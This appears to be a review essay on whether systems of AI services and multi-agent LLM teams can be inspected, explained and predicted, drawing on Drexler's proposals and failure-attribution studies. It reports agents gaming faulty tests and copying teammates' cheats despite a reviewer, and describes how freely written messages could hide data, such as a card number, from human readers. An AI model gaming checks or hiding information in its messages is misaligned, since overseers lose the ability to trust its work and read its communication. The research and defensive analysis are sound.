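Drexler's example is machine translation. He describes a translation system as a function from one string of text to another. This gives a caller very little information, since a program that answered every request with "clouds are white" would also fit the description. The rest of the task is implicit in the training examples, the measure of success and the limits on resources. Drexler notes that developers never formally specify what it means to translate. He counts this in favor of his proposal, since it shows that they can keep a system focused on one task without defining the task formally. It is a disadvantage for an inspector,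 who has no exact definition to check the system against.

Inspectors can test samples instead, but samples support only a statistical conclusion. If a translation service makes a serious error in 0.1% of messages, the chance that 3,000 independent tests all succeed is about 5%. An inspector who saw 3,000 good translations could therefore be fairly confident that the error rate was below one in 1,000. A shop that translated 20,000 messages a day could still have up to 20 serious errors daily. The calculation also assumes that customers' messages resemble the test messages, and messages in an unusual dialect or written to trick the service might not.

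Replacing a component becomes riskier too. O'Hearn and colleagues proved that programmers can safely rewrite a module's internals if the new version meets the same specification. Without a full specification, callers have to rely on the behaviour they have observed, as in Hyrum's law. A new translation model might be more accurate on average but write "forty pounds" where the old one wrote "£40", and the refund service might misread the amount.

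This problem doesn't affect every AI service equally. Drexler's later retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, predicts that AI systems will increasingly write software together with a proof that it is correct. A separate program can check the proof, so nobody needs to understand or trust the system that wrote it. Somebody still has to state what the software should do, which is feasible for adding up the price of a basket of shoes but much harder for deciding whether a customer deserves a refund.

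### Messages in ordinary language

Programs commonly communicate through typed interfaces, which accept only certain kinds of data. AI services often exchange messages in ordinary language, which is much less restrictive. A payment service that requires a number would return an error if it received "about forty pounds", but a language model would probably try to act on the message.

Ordinary language can also carry information that a reader wouldn't notice. If a service makes *n* choices with *k* options each, it can send *k*^*n* different messages. A 16-digit card number has 10^16 possible values. A refund service limited to the answers "yes", "no" and "ask a person" would need at least 34 answers to reveal one, because 3^33 is less than 10^16 and 3^34 is more. A service that writes freely could reveal it in one long letter by choosing between two synonyms, such as "sorry" and "apologies",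 in 54 places. An ordinary service has no reason to do this, but an inspector who looks only at the interface can rule out much less when the service writes freely.

Defenders of the proposal can reply that people can still record, read, filter and compare these messages. This is an advantage over a single neural network, whose internal signals are numbers. The shop could block any message that contained a 16-digit number, and could have another program reword each letter, which would scramble a code based on synonyms. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini similarly point out in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* that agents that repeatedly call a language model store their goals as ordinary text, which a person can read.

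Comparing services' answers works best when the services are independent. Drexler recommends having several systems propose answers and others criticize them. If two refund services each made the wrong decision in 5% of cases, and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.25% of cases (0.05 × 0.05). Staff could find the remaining errors by checking the cases where the services disagreed.

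In the 2023 article *Role Architectures*, Drexler suggests that researchers focus on what a system "reads, writes, or communicates", and design its memory so that people can interpret it. One commenter objected that AI systems talking to each other in human language would start to encode information that human readers couldn't see, and that more training would make this worse. A second commenter defended the approach but agreed that using human language doesn't guarantee that people can interpret the messages. The second commenter thought other AI systems could probably explain them, but that relying on this would be unwise. This commenter would accept unreadable messages among the models that develop a plan, as long as the plan itself called for concrete actions and was clearly explained.

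That position separates two of the tasks people call understanding. A manager deciding whether to approve a plan may need only the plan and good criticism of it, but an engineer investigating why the system proposed a bad plan also needs the earlier messages, which may be unreadable.

Developers may also have reasons to make messages less readable. In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai suggests that someone in a hurry could remove the part of a planning service that makes its plans suitable for people, and have it write plans for machines instead. Another commenter describes a language service that text classifiers, a keyboard's auto-correction and a translator all use, and that learns from all their errors. Shah agrees this could happen and says the main problem would be opacity. The signals the services shared would become more specialized and harder for people to interpret, although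 the diagram of services would look the same.

### One general model in many roles

Drexler wrote his report before large language models came into wide use. By 2023 he was describing "open agencies", in which some AI systems propose plans, others evaluate them, people choose one, and further systems carry it out in small steps. Drexler stressed that these are roles, and that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". A single general model could fill every role, sometimes with only a different set of instructions for each.

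This weakens some of the 2019 mechanisms. A general model already contains much knowledge of chemistry, law and programming, so a developer can't keep that knowledge out of the refund service by leaving it out of the messages. Restricting the messages still works for private facts, such as the card number a customer used this morning, provided the model hasn't retained them from another task. Drexler recommends starting each task fresh where possible, and making any lasting memory readable enough for people to check where its contents came from and how the system uses them.

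Watching calls also becomes less informative when one model does several jobs. If the same model reads complaints, decides refunds and writes replies, a record of which model handled each step would show the same name three times, much as a scheduler with more than 270,000 instances appeared as one service at Meta. Inspectors would also have to record the instructions for each call. Comparing answers would help less, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. But inspectors would have one model to study closely instead of hundreds.

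Drexler's broad prediction has held up better than his expectation about specialized parts. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits him with foreseeing that people would first encounter powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather than an "inscrutable independent agent". Drexler says in his retrospective that systems with many components have become dominant. But being right about how companies would build AI doesn't show that those systems are easy to inspect.

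In the retrospective, Drexler also makes a more modest claim about understanding than he did when he appealed to software in 2019. He compares AI systems to human institutions, which can send spacecraft to the Moon even though no one person understands everything involved. He argues that people can trust an organization because of how it assigns, checks and revises work, even if some of its members are unreliable. This may be a good reason to use such a system, but Drexler is assuming that people can do without fully understanding it. Experiments can test whether people can at least predict what several AI agents will do together.

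## Can observers explain and predict what a group of AI agents does?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as searching a database or sending a message, and uses the result to choose the next one. A multi-agent system has several agents working on a task. For example, the online shop could turn the four AI services that handle its complaints into agents.

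Like a service, an agent usually has its own job and sees only its instructions, its messages and any shared files. But a programmer writes the code that determines how a service handles a request, while an agent's behaviour depends on how a model interprets everything the agent has read, and may differ between runs. Agents can also choose which other agents to contact, so a dependency graph based on one day's complaints may not show which agents will work together on the next day's.

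### Finding the decisive mistake

Suppose a customer complains about a £40 pair of shoes. The order agent reports the price correctly, the refund agent misreads it and approves £400, and the reply agent tells the customer to expect £400. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and they blame the earliest if there are several. Here the decisive error is the refund agent's decision, because correcting only the reply would not stop the payment.

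The researchers collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer factual questions. Three experts needed about 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per failure, to label the agent and step responsible. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

GPT-4o then did the same task. When it read a whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases, compared with about 21% for random guessing. It found the right step most often when it read the log one step at a time, but its success rate was still 14.2%, slightly better than the 12% expected by chance. These two scores come from different methods, although the paper's abstract lists both under "the best method". On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, GPT-4o almost never found the right step.

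The results were more useful when combined across failures. In one system with many failures, every method correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors. That could help a developer choose which agent to improve, but the shop couldn't rely on it to explain one customer's refund.

### Recording what each agent saw

The logs in that test contained what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. In the shop, such a log might show the refund agent approving £400 without showing whether it had received "£40" or "£400". In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers could not reliably find the cause from these logs in at least 21% of the 184 cases.

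They collected 220 new failures using a program that sat between the agents and the language model and recorded every request, response and tool call. They then removed parts of the record to see how much each part helped an automated diagnosis.

| Record available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except descriptions of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
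| Everything except the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither descriptions nor inputs | 54% | 17% |

Engineers can store much of this information with the tracing tools they already use for services. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI describe how to record a call to a model or tool as a span, with details such as the model's name and the amount of text it processed. Recording the text itself is optional, partly because it may contain private data. A shop that leaves out the text would know that the refund agent called the model and how long the call took, but not what price the agent saw.

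Even with a full record, observers can disagree about which agent is to blame. Suppose the shop adds an agent to check refunds, and this checker approves the £400 refund. Zhang and colleagues would still blame the refund agent, because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the checker failed to do its job. Scores from the two tests are therefore not directly comparable.

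### Higher scores on easier tests

Scores on newer tests are much higher. *ReCast* (2026) describes one of these tests, Who&When Pro, which contains 12,326 failures. Researchers created each failure by adding one error to a successful run and kept only the runs that then failed, so the cause is known in advance. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) used 311 of these runs, in which an agent plays a text game. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8% of them, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2%. Since the newer model did no better, the increase from 14.2% may be due more to the test than to better models.

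Xu and Gao also found that a simple program could identify the faulty step in all 311 runs from the words in each step, taken separately. The program could not detect contradictions between steps, so it must have learned how the added errors tended to be worded. Small models trained on the benchmark's answers scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error. The models had learned that the agent's recorded reasoning stopped at the error, a side effect of how the benchmark's creators had added it.

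Mistakes that agents make on their own are probably a better guide. In a different benchmark, with 55 such failures, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found the first faulty step in 54.5% of cases. These tests did not include the models that named the faulty component in about 87% of cases in ordinary software, so higher scores may already be possible.

Checking how agents use each other's messages also helps. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program correctly calculated that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. A dependency graph would show that the agent used the result, but not that the agent misread it. Across 1,228 failures, information about dependencies alone gave mixed results. Also checking how agents used the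 information raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in all four groups of failures where the researchers tried it.

### Causes and coincidences

Some researchers sort failures into types instead of looking for one decisive step. Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied 150 traces and produced a taxonomy called MAST, which has 14 types of failure in three categories: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. For example, *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a group of agents that abandoned a correct minority view after criticizing each other's answers. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones confidently accepted an answer without checking that the earlier ones had found real evidence for it.

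The types of failure depend on how a system is built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that some failure types in the MAST taxonomy, such as losing the conversation history, occur only when agents share one process. Agents in separate processes have other problems that MAST doesn't include, such as never discovering that another agent has a useful ability. A failure can also belong to several types, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows each failure more than one label.

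Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that labels like these don't show whether something caused a failure or merely happened in the same run. Inadequate checking, for instance, is also common in successful runs. They argue that researchers should restore the system to a point before the failure, change only the suspected cause, and let the agents continue. The shop could rerun the refund decision with the price written as "£40" instead of "£40.00". If the agent approves the right amount far more often, the formatting probably contributed to the mistake.

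It is hard to restore an agent's surroundings exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then compared restored copies with the original run. The copies of each state always agreed with each other, so comparing only the copies would have made the replay look accurate. But they differed from the original in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the series of random numbers, and including it removed every difference. This experiment used a fixed script instead of a language model. With a model that runs on another company's machines, exact replay may be impossible, and researchers would have to compare many repeated runs.

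### How cheating spreads through a team

Developers usually test an AI model by itself before putting copies of it into a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that such tests can badly underestimate how often agents in a team will cheat. In 17 experiments, agents worked on programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass this test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

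When agents based on the model GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that labelled earlier submissions as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The increase from 7% to 94% came only partly from seeing a cheat, because the teams' instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Only four of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and instructions without the sentence. A small change in wording could therefore make a test of a single agent misleading even before the agent joined a team.

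Adding an accurate reviewer did not stop cheating from spreading between agents. Vaid added an AI agent that read each submission, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record copied the behaviour, although nearly all the cheats were labelled "rejected". Agents could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the faulty test. Someone inspecting only the reviewer would have found that it worked almost perfectly and missed the copying.

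Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and set one agent in each network to cheat. Every agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Where honest agents gave no warnings, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An observer who could see the links and the submissions could therefore predict fairly well where cheating would appear next. But when the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a forecast based on the first problem would have been wrong.

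The findings have other limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat. The experiments don't show how often cheating starts in the teams that companies use.

### Work that belongs to nobody

Agents can also do worse in a team without copying anyone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both on the test group of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. It had to treat at least 27 patients to reach 95%, and at $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of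 the others, the average cost would be at least $1,445. The researchers measured which goal the agents favored.

One study compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at three percentage points. A developer who had tried only the news task might have concluded that the model was safe to use in teams.

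The agents' transcripts helped explain the sepsis results. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix the problem when they did notice. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage averaged 24 percentage points, but it fell to four once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. Another AI model labelled the behaviours and had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. The same behaviours explained the gap less well on the news task.

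Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole program and give one programmer the authority to fix any part of it. This resembles giving each service a clear owner, except that one owner is responsible for the whole program. The remedy didn't remove the conflict between the goals, so catching more sepsis cases still cost more money. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models.

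### Messages that arrive but go unread

Agents that work for different people may not share a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served everyone, called a coordinator, with groups in which each person had their own agent. The separate agents could message each other. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings.

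| Setting | Measure | Separate agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% |
| Queue of software changes | Share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent and displaced patients both rebooked | 71% | 84% |

Results from small groups did not carry over to large ones. In the computing task, 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol's agents acted at least once in groups of four, but only 25% did in groups of 16.

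The fourth setting shows how a message log can mislead an observer. Agents arranged a group meal or trip, and one person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94% to 99% of completed orders and bookings, depending on the model, someone had sent the request to the agent that finalized the arrangement. But the request had entered the text that agent was working from before it finalized in only 47% to 67% of cases. When it had not, the result was much less likely to honor the request. An observer reading the log might conclude that the agent had ignored the request, even when the request had not entered that text in time.

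The researchers tested this explanation by rerunning failed cases with a rule that an agent must read all its messages before it pays. Opus 5 honored the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% in reruns without the rule. The rule helped because the agents were often acting too early. The researchers could see this only once they knew both when another agent had sent each message and when it reached the agent's working text.

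### When separate roles help

Dividing work among agents can make some failures easier to explain. In *AgentWebBench* (2026), a user's agent answers requests by contacting other agents that each control a collection of documents. The researchers could often assign blame by a fixed rule. The user's agent was responsible if it never contacted an agent that held a correct document, and the document agents were responsible otherwise. Applying the rule required only a record of contacts and knowledge of where the correct documents were, so nobody had to read the agents' reasoning. But the rule is crude, because it would assign blame to the document agents even if one returned the right document and the user's agent ignored it.

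Messages between agents can also stop errors from spreading. In one of Vaid's experiments, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected. After one honest agent warned that the test was faulty, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, two did. But when the system had already accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. People monitoring a team could see both the warning and the acceptance in its records and use them to estimate the risk of cheating.

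Separate agents can outperform a single one if they have good instructions. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told the Opus 5 agents to book urgent patients the same day, to act on information from another caller, and to finish booking before ending the call. The agents' success rate rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. The researchers wrote these instructions after studying how the agents failed, so they understood the group well enough to improve it only after observing it.

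*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that observers could also use a system's specification to predict which of MAST's failure types the system is most likely to have. For example, a team whose agents revise their answers after criticizing each other might tend to lose minority views. The paper says only that such prediction "appears feasible", and it illustrates the link between designs and failures with a few cases.

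Agents with the same model and information can be very predictable because they tend to make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that had to divide themselves between two options. Agents based on the model Haiku chose the same option in every condition, so an observer could have predicted each decision perfectly, but the group left capacity unused. Giving each agent a different number helped groups based on some other models split up. For Sol, this raised the average number of completed tasks from 6.00 to 7.25, while giving all nine agents the same number lowered it to 5.12.
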